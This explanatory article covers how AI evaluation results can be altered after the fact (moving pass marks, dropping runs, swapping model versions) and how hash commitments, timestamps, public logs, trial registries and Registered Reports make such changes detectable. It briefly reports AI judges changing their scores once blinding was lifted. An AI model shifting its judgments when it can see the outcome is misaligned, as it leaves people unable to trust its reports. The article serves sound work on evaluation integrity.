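# Commitment and immutability protocols for AI evaluations

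## What can be altered after an AI evaluation, and how a commitment works

An AI evaluation tests an AI system under stated conditions. The evaluators choose tasks, run a particular version of a model on them, score the outputs and draw a conclusion, for example that the model is accurate enough to sell or too dangerous to release. Developers often evaluate their own models, and the customers, regulators and researchers who rely on the result may see little more than a final score. They cannot easily tell whether the pass mark, the questions and the model in the write-up are the ones the evaluators started with.

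Commitment and immutability protocols make it possible to see changes made to an AI evaluation after the fact. At a known time, the evaluators fix some part of the evaluation, such as a pass mark, a set of questions, a model file or the raw record of a run, in a form they cannot change without leaving a trace. Some of these procedures are long-standing practices in medicine, psychology and archive-keeping, and others use cryptography.

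### One evaluation from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to sell a model that warns pharmacists about dangerous drug combinations. Its evaluators set a pass mark of 85 percent, write 200 questions, choose a version of the model and run it on the whole set five times, because language models do not always give the same answer twice. They store the thousand answers, mark each one right or wrong against an answer key, average the five scores and write a conclusion. The runs score 84, 79, 86, 81 and 85 percent, which averages 83, so the model fails.

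Every step in that sequence allows post hoc adjustments, meaning any changes to an evaluation's criteria, data, scoring or reporting after somebody has seen results.

| Step | Post hoc adjustment | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Moving the pass mark | At 80 percent instead of 85, the average of 83 passes |
| Test questions | Swapping or removing questions | Without five questions that the model missed in every run, the average is 85.1 |
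| Model version | Swapping the model | The company sells a cheaper version under the score of a better one |
| Run | Dropping runs | Without the runs at 79 and 81, the average is exactly 85 |
| Raw outputs | Editing outputs | Correcting 20 of the 1,000 stored answers lifts the average to 85 |
| Scoring | Changing the scorer | Half a mark for 40 of the 170 wrong answers lifts the average to 85 |
| Average | Changing the analysis | The best run, in place of the average, gives 86 |
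| Conclusion | Rewording the conclusion | "Failed" becomes "reached 85 percent in repeated testing", which is true of two runs |

Several of these changes are very small, but near a threshold, altering five questions out of 200 or two percent of the answers is enough to change the result. Most also come with a respectable reason, such as ambiguous questions, a slow server during the second run, or overly strict marking. A reader who sees only "85 percent" cannot tell whether such a reason was genuine.

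Scoring can cause problems even when nobody intends to cheat, because evaluators now often have another language model do it. In a pilot study in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), AI judges changed their scores on some tasks once the blinding was lifted. The paper proposes a protocol that keeps scores blind until a later disclosure.

Other recent proposals try to close several of the gaps at once. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a protocol for auditing AI agents that do research. The evaluators register the task, model, tools, budgets, baseline, stopping procedure and statistical analysis before the run. Each audit they start uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if they never finish it. This removes most of the benefit of dropping runs, because a company that starts twenty audits and publishes only the best still uses up the allowance for all twenty.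 *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for decentralised AI services, addresses model swapping by having developers register a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model, that they could not modify afterwards. If they withdrew, the score would become invalid. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) addresses swapped questions and altered answer keys by proposing that validators commit to the tests and answers before publication.

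### Corrections, observations and interpretations

Evaluators ought to make some changes after an evaluation. If a pharmacist reads the 200 questions and finds that the answer key is wrong on three of them, the score would stay wrong unless the evaluators corrected the key.

A rule against all changes after publication would prevent the correction of mistakes. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe an example from economics. "Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that annual growth falls by about two percent once a country's external debt reaches 60 percent of its output. Advocates of austerity relied on the paper after the financial crisis. Economists who tried to replicate it found missing data and calculation errors, and when they redid the analysis, they found no common trend across the OECD countries.

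Correcting a result also depends on someone having kept the raw data. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a 2006 check of a journal that required authors to deposit their data. Of the 266 articles that should have had an entry in the archive, only 68 did, and the investigators could replicate just 14 of 62 empirical studies.

Whether a change is honest depends less on the kind of change than on whether the evaluators disclose it, keep the old version next to the new one, and give a reason that would hold whichever way the score moved. Removing five questions, for example, can be a repair or a fraud. The evaluators also have to look for errors evenly. Suppose the evaluators in the example recheck the answer key only for the 170 answers marked wrong. Correcting the errors they find can only raise the score, because any answers wrongly marked correct are among the 830 that nobody rechecked.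 The new average would be biased even though each correction was accurate.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams make a related distinction between prediction and postdiction, an explanation formed after seeing the data. Postdiction is a normal part of research, but presenting it as prediction gives readers too much confidence in it. Reviewers can tell the two apart when researchers preregister a study, which means storing a dated statement of its questions, methods and decision rules before they have results.

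A protocol that has to prevent fraud and still allow corrections needs to treat observations and interpretations differently. Observations are the record of what happened during a run, including prompts, outputs, tool calls, settings and errors. Interpretations are what people later derive from that record, such as scores, exclusions, averages and conclusions. Observations should never change, but evaluators may change interpretations if they do so openly and keep the earlier version. For example, leaving the 79 percent run out of the average is an interpretation, and anyone can dispute it as long as the run's file exists. Deleting the file would destroy the observation they need to do so.

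Evaluators choose the pass mark, the questions and the model before the run, so they have to commit to these choices before they commit to the outputs. An evaluation therefore needs at least two dated records, one of the plan and one of the observations.

### Hash functions and commitments

The simplest way to commit to an evaluation plan is to publish it. This is often enough for a pass mark, though an evaluator may want to keep the mark from people who are still tuning the model. Publishing test questions is more of a problem, because a developer could then train a model on them. When a text has to stay secret, evaluators need a way to commit to it now and reveal it later.

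A hash function helps with this by turning a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The common function SHA-256 produces a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file holds one word or all the weights of a large model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies SHA-256 and related functions in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015). NIST calls these functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. Any change to a message will almost certainly change its digest. If the company publishes the digest of its question file in March and the file itself in June, it can still edit the questions in between, but anyone can detect the edit by hashing the June file and comparing the digests.

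A commitment is a published value that fixes some content without showing it. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, compares it to a locked opaque box. The sender puts a message in the box, hands it over and sends the key later. The receiver learns nothing about the message until the key arrives, a property cryptographers call hiding. The sender cannot change the message after handing over the box, a property they call binding. The idea is older than computers. The physicist Robert Hooke announced his law of springs as the string ceiiinosssttuv, and only later gave the Latin sentence that the letters spell, *ut tensio sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). The binding was loose, because the same letters might also have spelled another sentence.

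Rotem defines hiding and binding exactly. In the definition of hiding, an opponent picks two messages and receives a commitment to one of them, chosen at random. The commitment is hiding if the opponent's chance of identifying the chosen message is not noticeably better than one half. It is binding if nobody can feasibly produce one commitment and two different messages that both open it.

The usual construction from a hash function H is

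c = H(nonce || message)

where the nonce is a secret random string and the sign || means that one string follows the other. The evaluators publish c. To open the commitment they publish the nonce and the message, and anyone can recompute the hash.

The nonce keeps the committed value hidden. Suppose the company commits to its pass mark without a nonce and publishes only the digest of a whole number between 0 and 100. An engineer can hash "0", "1", "2" and so on, and find the match after at most 101 guesses. Putting the number in a sentence hardly helps, because trying a thousand likely wordings takes at most 101,000 guesses, which is still trivial for a computer. Ed Felten of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, made the same point in 2012 about hashed Social Security numbers. A laptop can hash all of the roughly one billion possible numbers in less time than it takes to get a cup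 of coffee. An analyst who indexed the digests in advance could look up the number behind any of them at once.

A random 256-bit nonce prevents the engineer from finding the pass mark by guessing. A correct guess now produces a match only when combined with the right nonce, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible nonces, too many to try. *Commitments and Zero-Knowledge* (Silde, 2025) gives the general rule that a bare hash hides a message only if the message itself looks random, while a hash that includes a random string can hide a message that is easy to guess. Both kinds of hash are binding as long as nobody can find a collision, which is two different inputs with the same digest.

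Rotem also calculates how safe the construction is, treating the hash as a perfectly random function. If an attacker can compute q hashes, and the nonce and digest are both 256 bits long, the attacker's chance of guessing which of two values was committed is at most q / (2²⁵⁶ − q) better than a coin toss. The chance of opening the commitment in two ways is at most (q² + 1) / 2²⁵⁶. For q = 2⁸⁰, roughly a million billion billion hashes, the second figure is about one in 10²⁹ and the first is far smaller. Real hash functions are not perfectly random, so this is good evidence of safety but not proof. Seurin points out in *Commitment Schemes* that binding follows directly from the difficulty of finding collisions, but hiding needs a stronger assumption, because a function could resist collisions and still reveal the first bit of every message.

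The nonce must have a fixed length. Otherwise, a company that had committed to a pass mark of "85" could later claim that the 8 was the last character of the nonce and the pass mark was 5, and the hash would still match. Rotem's version prevents this because its nonce always has the same number of bits.

In a commit-reveal procedure, a participant publishes a commitment first and the content afterwards. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast real events, uses this procedure. In each round, an agent assigns probabilities to a set of yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It hashes the forecasts together with the round's number and a secret 32-byte string, and submits the hash to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. After the deadline, the agent reveals the forecasts and the secret, and a program on the blockchain checks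 that they match the hash. Agents therefore cannot copy one another's forecasts or revise their own. The secret string is essential because each probability is a whole number from 0 to 10,000. Without it, anybody could work out the forecast in a single-question round from its hash in at most 10,001 guesses.

Some designs leave out the nonce. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) describes a fixed-size record for each event in an AI system, with separate digests for fields such as inputs, outputs and settings, and a signature over the whole record. Kao proves that one record cannot stand for two different events, and compares this to the binding property of commitments. However, the basic construction hashes each field without adding randomness, so the digest of a field that contained only "yes" or "no" would be binding but wouldn't hide the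 answer. The signature stops outsiders from forging records, but a company that holds the signing key can sign an invented output as easily as a real one.

A commitment also does not force anyone to open it. The company can lose the nonce, or claim that it did. A protocol therefore needs a rule for unopened commitments, and the obvious one is to treat them as failed evaluations.

### Timestamps and public logs

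A commitment is of little use if nobody can tell when it was made, and outsiders have reason to doubt a date supplied by the company itself. A trusted timestamp is evidence from an independent party or a public log that a digest existed no later than a given time.

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the standard method. The company sends a digest to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it. The authority never receives the file, and the protocol forbids it to examine the digest beyond checking its length. Because the clock has a margin of error, a reader can ordinarily tell which of two stamps came first only if they are further apart than the sum of their margins. If each stamp is accurate to within a minute, a plan stamped ninety seconds before the first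 output does not clearly come first.

The weak point is the authority's signing key, which a thief could use to backdate stamps. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a trail of every stamp it issues, or that users get stamps from two authorities. They also recommend renewing old stamps, because no key stays safe forever. Hash functions also become less secure over time. The 2001 text mentions MD5 and SHA-1 as example hash functions, and cryptographers have since produced collisions for both.

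OpenTimestamps uses the Bitcoin blockchain to timestamp digests instead of relying on an authority. Its developer, Peter Todd, explains that the service combines any number of digests into one transaction, which makes each stamp practically free. However, the stamps are imprecise. Todd expects the time on a Bitcoin block to be accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly within a day. That is precise enough for a plan that evaluators file a week before the run, but not for one they file the same morning.

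All of this proves only that a file existed by a certain time. The company could still have seen results before writing it. For example, it could run the model privately on Monday, see 83 percent, write a plan on Tuesday with a pass mark of 80, have it stamped, and hold the official run on Wednesday. Every date would be correct. To rule this out, someone outside the company has to keep the questions or the model out of its reach until the commitment is public. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* partly addresses this by having an evaluator guard the private reference data and keeping the final scores sealed until the registered rule has picked the entry that counts.

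A stamp is not evidence that the contents are true either, since the company could make up a thousand answers and stamp those. Todd discusses the similar case of an archived copy of a website that turns up in a lawsuit. The stamp does not prove the copy is authentic, but it narrows suspicion to people who could have tampered with it before the date of the stamp, which was probably well before anyone expected a lawsuit. Similarly, if evaluators stamp the raw outputs within minutes of a run, anyone who wants to edit them has only those minutes to do it.

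Conflicting files that were all stamped in advance are harder to deal with. Todd points out that someone who wants to prove what a colleague wrote in a chat a year ago could, with enough foresight, have stamped two conflicting logs. The company could likewise stamp a separate plan for each pass mark from 75 to 85 and later open whichever suits the result. The stamps would not show that one company had requested them all, because the protocol of Adams and colleagues leaves out the requester's identity.

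An append-only public log is a partial solution. The best-known examples record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe a log that arranges its entries in a tree of digests, each computed from the two below it, with a single digest at the top. When the log grows, its operator can prove that the new version still contains everything in the old one, using at most 21 digests for a million entries. The logs let website owners notice a bad certificate and act on it, but do not prevent anyone from issuing one. Laurie and colleagues say the same mechanism could record any kind of data, which would include commitments to evaluation plans. They also warn that a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different people, so users must either trust the operator or compare what they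 see.

People can use even an honestly kept log to find rival plans only if each entry is labeled with the company and the evaluation. Eleven entries for one evaluation would then immediately look odd, as would an entry that nobody ever opened.

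## Clinical trial registries: catching changed outcomes

Clinical trial registries are public logs of labeled plans, and medicine has used them for more than twenty years. A clinical trial assigns people to a treatment or a comparison group and measures what happens to them. Before the trial starts, the researchers write a plan called the protocol. It names a primary outcome, which is the main measure for judging the treatment, and usually several secondary outcomes. For a blood pressure drug, the primary outcome might be blood pressure after 12 months.

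Registries arose because doctors could not trust the published record. Companies and researchers often left disappointing trials unpublished, so the journals contained too many successes. Some also reported a different main measure from the one they had planned or registered, without saying so, which is called outcome switching. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The researchers can then call that outcome primary and report a positive result, and readers of the paper cannot see the other nine.

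### The rule, the law and the edit history

Registration was largely voluntary until medical journals made it a condition of publication. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial only if the researchers had registered it by the time they began enrolling patients. The rule applied to trials that started enrolling after July 1, 2005. Trials already under way had until September 13 to register.

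*Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) listed 20 fields that researchers had to fill in, including the sponsor, the treatment, the eligibility criteria, the target number of patients, the primary outcome and the key secondary outcomes. Each outcome needs a measurement time, since a drug that lowers blood pressure at three months may have stopped working by twelve. The current version of the rule, ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials*, has 24 fields. It adds that late registration, for example when researchers submit their paper, serves none of the purposes of registering.

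Registration, like any timestamped plan, doesn't prevent a company from doing a secret run first. This is much harder in medicine than in AI, because a large heart trial takes years and needs many patients and doctors.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) sets similar requirements for most trials of drugs and medical devices after the earliest phase. According to slides from COGR, an association of US research institutions, researchers must register a trial within 21 days after the first participant enrolls and report results within a year of the last examination or treatment for the primary outcome. Violations can lead to fines of up to $10,000 a day. Researchers who register during those 21 days meet the legal deadline but can still be too late for a journal.

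Researchers may edit an entry after registering, and often should, because plans change. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, keeps every version. DataLookout's *How to Get Alerted When a ClinicalTrials.gov Record Changes* (2026) explains that a reader can select any two versions and see deletions struck out in red and additions in green. The list of versions has less detail. For one Rett syndrome trial, it shows that the sections on status, oversight and contacts changed on July 24, 2026, but the edits themselves appear only in the comparison view. The registry doesn't use cryptography for any of this, so readers have to trust its operator, the US National Library of Medicine, to keep the old versions intact.

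### Fewer successes after 2000

If outcome switching was common before registries, a smaller share of trials should have succeeded once researchers had to name their outcomes in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found such a drop in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

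The later trials also suggest how switching outcomes might have produced the earlier successes. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to make those measures primary, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56 percent) could have been reported as successes, almost exactly the earlier rate.

The comparison still does not establish that registration caused the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow causal inferences. Registration coincides perfectly with publication date in this sample, so its effect cannot be separated from that of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin find some rival explanations unlikely, such as tougher comparisons in the later trials, since 64 percent of those trials tested against a placebo, compared with 60 percent of the earlier ones. However, ordinary heart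 care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

A trial also counts as "registered" here if it was registered at any time before publication, possibly years after the first patient enrolled. Twelve of the 25 later trials started before 1997, the year of the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov. Most of those twelve probably enrolled patients before they could have registered there, so their entries do not prove that the researchers chose the primary outcome before seeing any data.

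### COMPare: 67 trials and 58 letters

A more direct way to study outcome switching is to compare each paper with its trial's plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. Only 29 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so for the others they generally used the last registry entry from before the start. They then searched the paper and its appendices for each planned outcome. A second researcher checked the work and a senior one repeated it. Assessing each trial took between one and seven hours.

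COMPare judged trial reports against CONSORT, a reporting guideline that all five journals were listed as endorsing. CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes after a trial has started if they disclose the change in the paper and give reasons. COMPare therefore counted every openly declared change as correct reporting.

Even by that standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87 percent) fell short. Of the 97 primary outcomes in the plans, 74 were reported correctly, four were included but not identified as primary, and 19 were omitted. The papers included 55 percent of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also added 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial. CONSORT requires researchers to declare new outcomes, but they declared only 14 percent.

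The team wrote a letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
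| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

The *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes but rejected every letter. *The Lancet* gives readers two weeks to submit a letter, but took an average of 150 days to print those it accepted. The *BMJ* and *Annals* posted letters online immediately. The *BMJ* published the only formal correction of outcomes among the 58 papers, which was 149 words long.

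Editors at the *New England Journal* wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", and that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registration and the protocol. They also said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned ones they printed. *JAMA*'s editors replied that inaccurate entries were more the responsibility of the people overseeing the registries. Editors at *Annals* preferred protocols to registry entries, but none of the journal's five trials had a publicly available pre-trial protocol.

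Goldacre and colleagues were judging criticism of their own work in this dispute, but they published their coding sheets for every trial so that the authors and editors could look for mistakes. They acknowledge two errors among 756 discrepancies. The *New England Journal* gave journalists a list of six supposed errors about one trial, and COMPare rejected all six. In one of them, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment.

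COMPare covered only six weeks at five prestigious journals, but its findings fit older ones. It found at least one missing primary outcome in 19 percent of trials. A 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, found a discrepancy in a primary outcome in a median of 31 percent of trials. Rates vary by specialty. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a review from November 2026, cites a study that found outcome switching in 39 of 216 cancer trials, or 18 percent.

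### When a change is justified

A better defense than lack of space, also available to editors and trialists, was that trials can run for years, and an outcome that seemed sensible at the start may turn out to be a poor one. The *Annals* editors wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship".

In a companion paper on the researchers' replies, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) describe a team that had planned to report length of hospital stay but instead reported survivors' length of stay and the number of days to death separately. Patients who die early have short stays, so a harmful treatment could otherwise seem to send people home sooner. This was a sound reason for the change, but the team's paper did not mention the change, so readers could not judge it.

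Another trial team objected that COMPare's way of counting exaggerated the problem. The team had measured symptoms of depression and anxiety at several points over two years, and COMPare counted each time point as a separate outcome, which came to 21 unregistered outcomes in a single trial. The objection has some merit, because repeating the same questionnaires gives researchers less freedom than using 21 unrelated measures would, and the total of 365 new outcomes includes cases like this. But researchers can also get a lucky result by choosing among time points, which is why they are expected to set the timing in advance under the CONSORT guidelines.

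Some editors and trialists argued that a discrepancy does not matter if the main conclusion stays the same. That may be true of many individual papers, but eight studies in the 2015 review examined how switching outcomes affected statistical significance, and they found that it favored significant outcomes in half the trials.

### One trial's outcomes in February, June and July

PATHWAY-2, a comparison of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, shows why the edit history matters. According to Goldacre and colleagues, its ClinicalTrials.gov entry listed one set of outcomes in February 2015 and a different set in July. A June protocol matched neither set. *The Lancet* published the trial that autumn, and COMPare sent a letter about the trial's outcomes.

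The trialists replied that ClinicalTrials.gov had listed every primary and secondary outcome in the paper before they locked the data and learned which patients had taken which drug. This is a serious defense, because researchers cannot easily pick the outcome that favors one drug without knowing who took it. Under CONSORT, however, trialists should explain any change made after the trial starts. If the trialists are right, the July entry contains all of the paper's outcomes, and a reader would need the February version to see that the list had changed.

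The paper could have declared this change in one sentence, saying that the researchers revised the outcomes in July, before unblinding, and why. Goldacre and colleagues do this in COMPare's own paper, where they state that the original protocol did not include two measures the team added at the end of the project. Readers who distrust late additions can therefore discount those two numbers. One was the share of trials with any discrepancy in a primary outcome, which the team needed for comparison with the 2015 review. The other was the share with a public protocol, which they added because some editors had called protocols more reliable than registries.

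Declarations like this are rare. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined the full registry histories of 1,746 trials completed at German university medical centers between 2009 and 2017. In 23 percent, the registered primary outcome changed after the trial had started. The study also compared the registry with the published paper for a sample of 292 trials. The primary outcome had changed at some stage in 161 of these (55 percent), and only two of the 161 papers reported the change. Many changes were minor, such as a new follow-up time, but in 67 trials the investigators had added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped one with a secondary outcome.

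In 41 of the 292 trials (14 percent), the latest entry matched the paper and only the older versions revealed a change. Of the full 1,746 trials, 131 had their registered primary outcome changed after the paper appeared. Researchers were more open in one smaller sample from early in the pandemic. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* reports changes to the primary outcome in 19 of 87 registry entries, and the papers justified eight of the changes.

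### Late, vague and missing entries

An edit history is also of limited use if it starts too late. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Researchers had registered 146 of them late, with a median delay of 193 days, and 23 not at all. Of the 176 trials, 155 were eventually published, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only about a sixth of the published papers explicitly disclosed the registration problem.

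Asking researchers does not help much either. When the *BMJ*'s submission form asked researchers with late-registered trials whether they had registered in advance, 72 answered, and 60 of them wrongly said yes. Blanco and colleagues took enrollment dates from the manuscripts because researchers sometimes change the start date in the registry to make a late registration look early enough. The registry's edit history can also reveal these changes. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment*, which covers COVID-19 trials, identifies two trials whose start dates had been moved in this way. It also lists 39 late registrations, 11 of them made after the study had ended.

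Timely registration has become more common in some places. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that the share of trials registered on time rose from 52 percent of those that finished in 2014 to 71 percent of those that finished in 2017.

Vague entries are harder to count. In 2005 De Angelis and colleagues complained that some companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. Similarly, if an outcome is registered only as "seizure rate", the researchers can decide later who counts the seizures and over what period without visibly departing from the plan. Listing many primary outcomes has a similar effect, and one of the 87 pandemic entries listed 16.

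Trials that report no results are the oldest problem, and the law has not solved it. On March 30, 2026, the US drug regulator, the FDA, sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers after its internal analysis found no results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 29.6 percent of the studies that very probably had to report them. Enforcement has been mild. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a law firm's summary from 2026, counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the FDA sent letters to two more companies in October.

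The European figures look better. According to the European Medicines Agency, fewer than 10 percent of trials due to report now lack results (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*). A study that Bruckner discussed in May found that half of trials broke the EU's transparency rules. The two figures may measure different things, since a trial that reports late breaks the rules but no longer lacks results. Regulators also do not seem to check whether the uploaded documents contain what the law requires, and earlier research found some without basic outcome data.

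### Who compares the entry with the report

A program can detect missing results with little more than a due date and a check for whether results exist. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that tracks trials covered by the US law and ranks their sponsors. The institute built it because the FDA did not track compliance publicly.

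Detecting changed outcomes still requires a human reader, and even careful readers disagree. When reviewers in the German study compared registry entries with papers, their agreement before discussion was only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Holst and colleagues attribute this partly to papers that did not clearly identify their primary outcome.

It is also unclear who should compare the registry entry with the paper. CU Anschutz's *Audit History of your Record…Only a Click Away* (2021), a notice from a US medical campus, warns researchers that editors routinely check the edit history and that late changes have made papers harder to publish. COMPare's results suggest that in 2015 the leading journals either did not check or did not act on what they found. The ICMJE makes authors, not editors, responsible for explaining discrepancies between registry results and published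 ones. A registry therefore exposes a changed outcome only if someone compares the entry with the paper.

AI evaluators could compare a plan with the final report with much less work than it takes in medicine. A program can check a numerical pass mark, a fixed number of runs and the digest of a question file against the report in seconds. If the plan says only that the model must be "reliably accurate", people will have to read both documents and argue about what the phrase meant.

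## Registered Reports: acceptance before the results exist

Journals can build a comparison of plan and paper into peer review. In a Registered Report, a format the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, the editors decide whether to publish a study before anyone has its results. Psychologists have adopted the format, and a few researchers have tried to bring it into machine learning.

### Two rounds of review

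Suppose some psychologists want to know whether background music helps people memorize a list of words. Normally they would run the experiment, write it up and send the paper to a journal. In stage 1 of a Registered Report, they send only the introduction and the methods, including the number of participants, the measure of memory, the rules for excluding people and the statistical test. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the method can answer it, and they can ask for changes before the researchers run the experiment. If the plan is good enough, the editor grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

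The researchers collect data only after that. At stage 2 they submit the full paper, and reviewers check whether the team kept to the plan and whether the conclusions follow from the data. Reviewers cannot reject the paper for finding that music made no difference. If the researchers notice that music helped the older participants, they can report this in a separate section for exploratory analysis, so that readers know nobody predicted it.

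An ordinary preregistration includes a dated plan but does not commit a journal to publishing the study. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, points out that preregistering a study does not necessarily make a journal more likely to accept it. O'Mahony also found that papers with more positive results tended to receive more citations, which gives journals a reason to prefer such papers.

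This preference can distort the published record even when every researcher is honest. In a hypothetical example, 100 labs each test one hypothesis and follow a preregistered plan. Ten of the hypotheses are true, and each experiment has an 80 percent chance of a positive result if its hypothesis is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false. On average, the labs will get eight correct positive results and four or five false ones. If journals publish only the positive results, more than a third of the published findings will be wrong. If journals accept all 100 studies in advance, readers also see the 87 or 88 negative results and can take them into account when judging the positive ones.

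Preregistration can leave the missing studies hidden, because platforms such as OSF and AsPredicted let authors keep a timestamped plan private until they choose to release it (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023, *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*). A plan whose study failed can stay private forever, like a commitment that nobody opens. With a Registered Report, the journal holds the plan, so it knows the study exists. The researchers could still withdraw a disappointing paper, but they would give up a guaranteed publication.

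As with any dated plan, a dishonest team could secretly run the experiment before submitting the plan, especially if the AI model is already public. Stage 1 review makes this somewhat less rewarding, because reviewers may demand a different design from the one the team tried.

### Fewer hypotheses hold up

If journals and researchers filter out negative results, Registered Reports should contain more of them than standard papers do. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, tested this by looking at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and a random sample of 152 standard papers that tested hypotheses. O'Mahony later compared 170 Registered Reports in psychology, health and related fields with standard papers from the same journals and period, and counted every hypothesis.

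| Comparison | Supported in Registered Reports | Supported in standard papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, first hypothesis only | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony, all hypotheses, full or partial support | 46% | 78% |
| O'Mahony, all hypotheses, full support only | 35% | 62% |

(O'Mahony's figures are averages of each paper's share.)

The most obvious rival explanation is that researchers use the format for riskier ideas. A team that doubts its hypothesis has good reason to secure acceptance in advance, while a team that expects a clear success can submit a finished paper as usual. More careful researchers may also prefer the format, in which case their habits, rather than the two rounds of review, would explain part of the difference.

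Riskier hypotheses could explain why the figure for Registered Reports is low, but not why the figure for standard papers is so high. Psychologists commonly aim for experiments with an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect. Even if every hypothesis in the standard papers were true, such experiments would support only about 80 percent of them, yet the papers report support for 96 percent. The 44 percent in Registered Reports is much easier to believe, because experiments with the same chance of detection and a 5 percent false positive rate would produce it if about half the hypotheses were true. This calculation is rough, since some experiments are more sensitive and some authors count mixed results as support. But it suggests that much of the gap comes from selection in the standard literature, which Scheel and colleagues also consider a plausible cause.

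O'Mahony's comparison addresses some weaknesses of the earlier study. Only three of the journals in that study published both kinds of paper, so stricter journals might have accounted for part of the difference. Researchers writing standard papers may also put their successful hypotheses first, which would inflate a count of first hypotheses. O'Mahony found a smaller but still large gap, 32 percentage points instead of 52. However, O'Mahony's coders knew which papers were Registered Reports, and O'Mahony did not preregister the comparison because the coding rules were still developing. Neither study can show that the format caused the difference, because researchers chose which format to use.

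A more direct sign that the format works would be less HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), or passing off an after-the-fact explanation as a prediction. O'Mahony compared 12 Registered Reports with 12 standard papers and found some evidence of HARKing, all of it in the standard papers. The sample is tiny, but HARKing is common. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 54 percent admitted to it.

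### Departures from the plan

With ordinary preregistration, nobody has the job of holding researchers to their plans. O'Mahony notes that departures seem frequent, and readers may never hear of them. The Transparent Psi Project, a study of claimed psychic abilities, was designed to show how researchers could make their reports more credible, but James Kennedy audited it and found that even this project had departed from its protocol. In response to the audit, Kekecs and colleagues (2023) published *Correction to Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*.

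Many plans are also too vague to check. O'Mahony cites a study of preregistrations in which readers' agreement on the number of hypotheses in a plan fell as low as 14 percent. If readers cannot agree on how many hypotheses a plan contains, they can hardly tell whether the paper tested them all.

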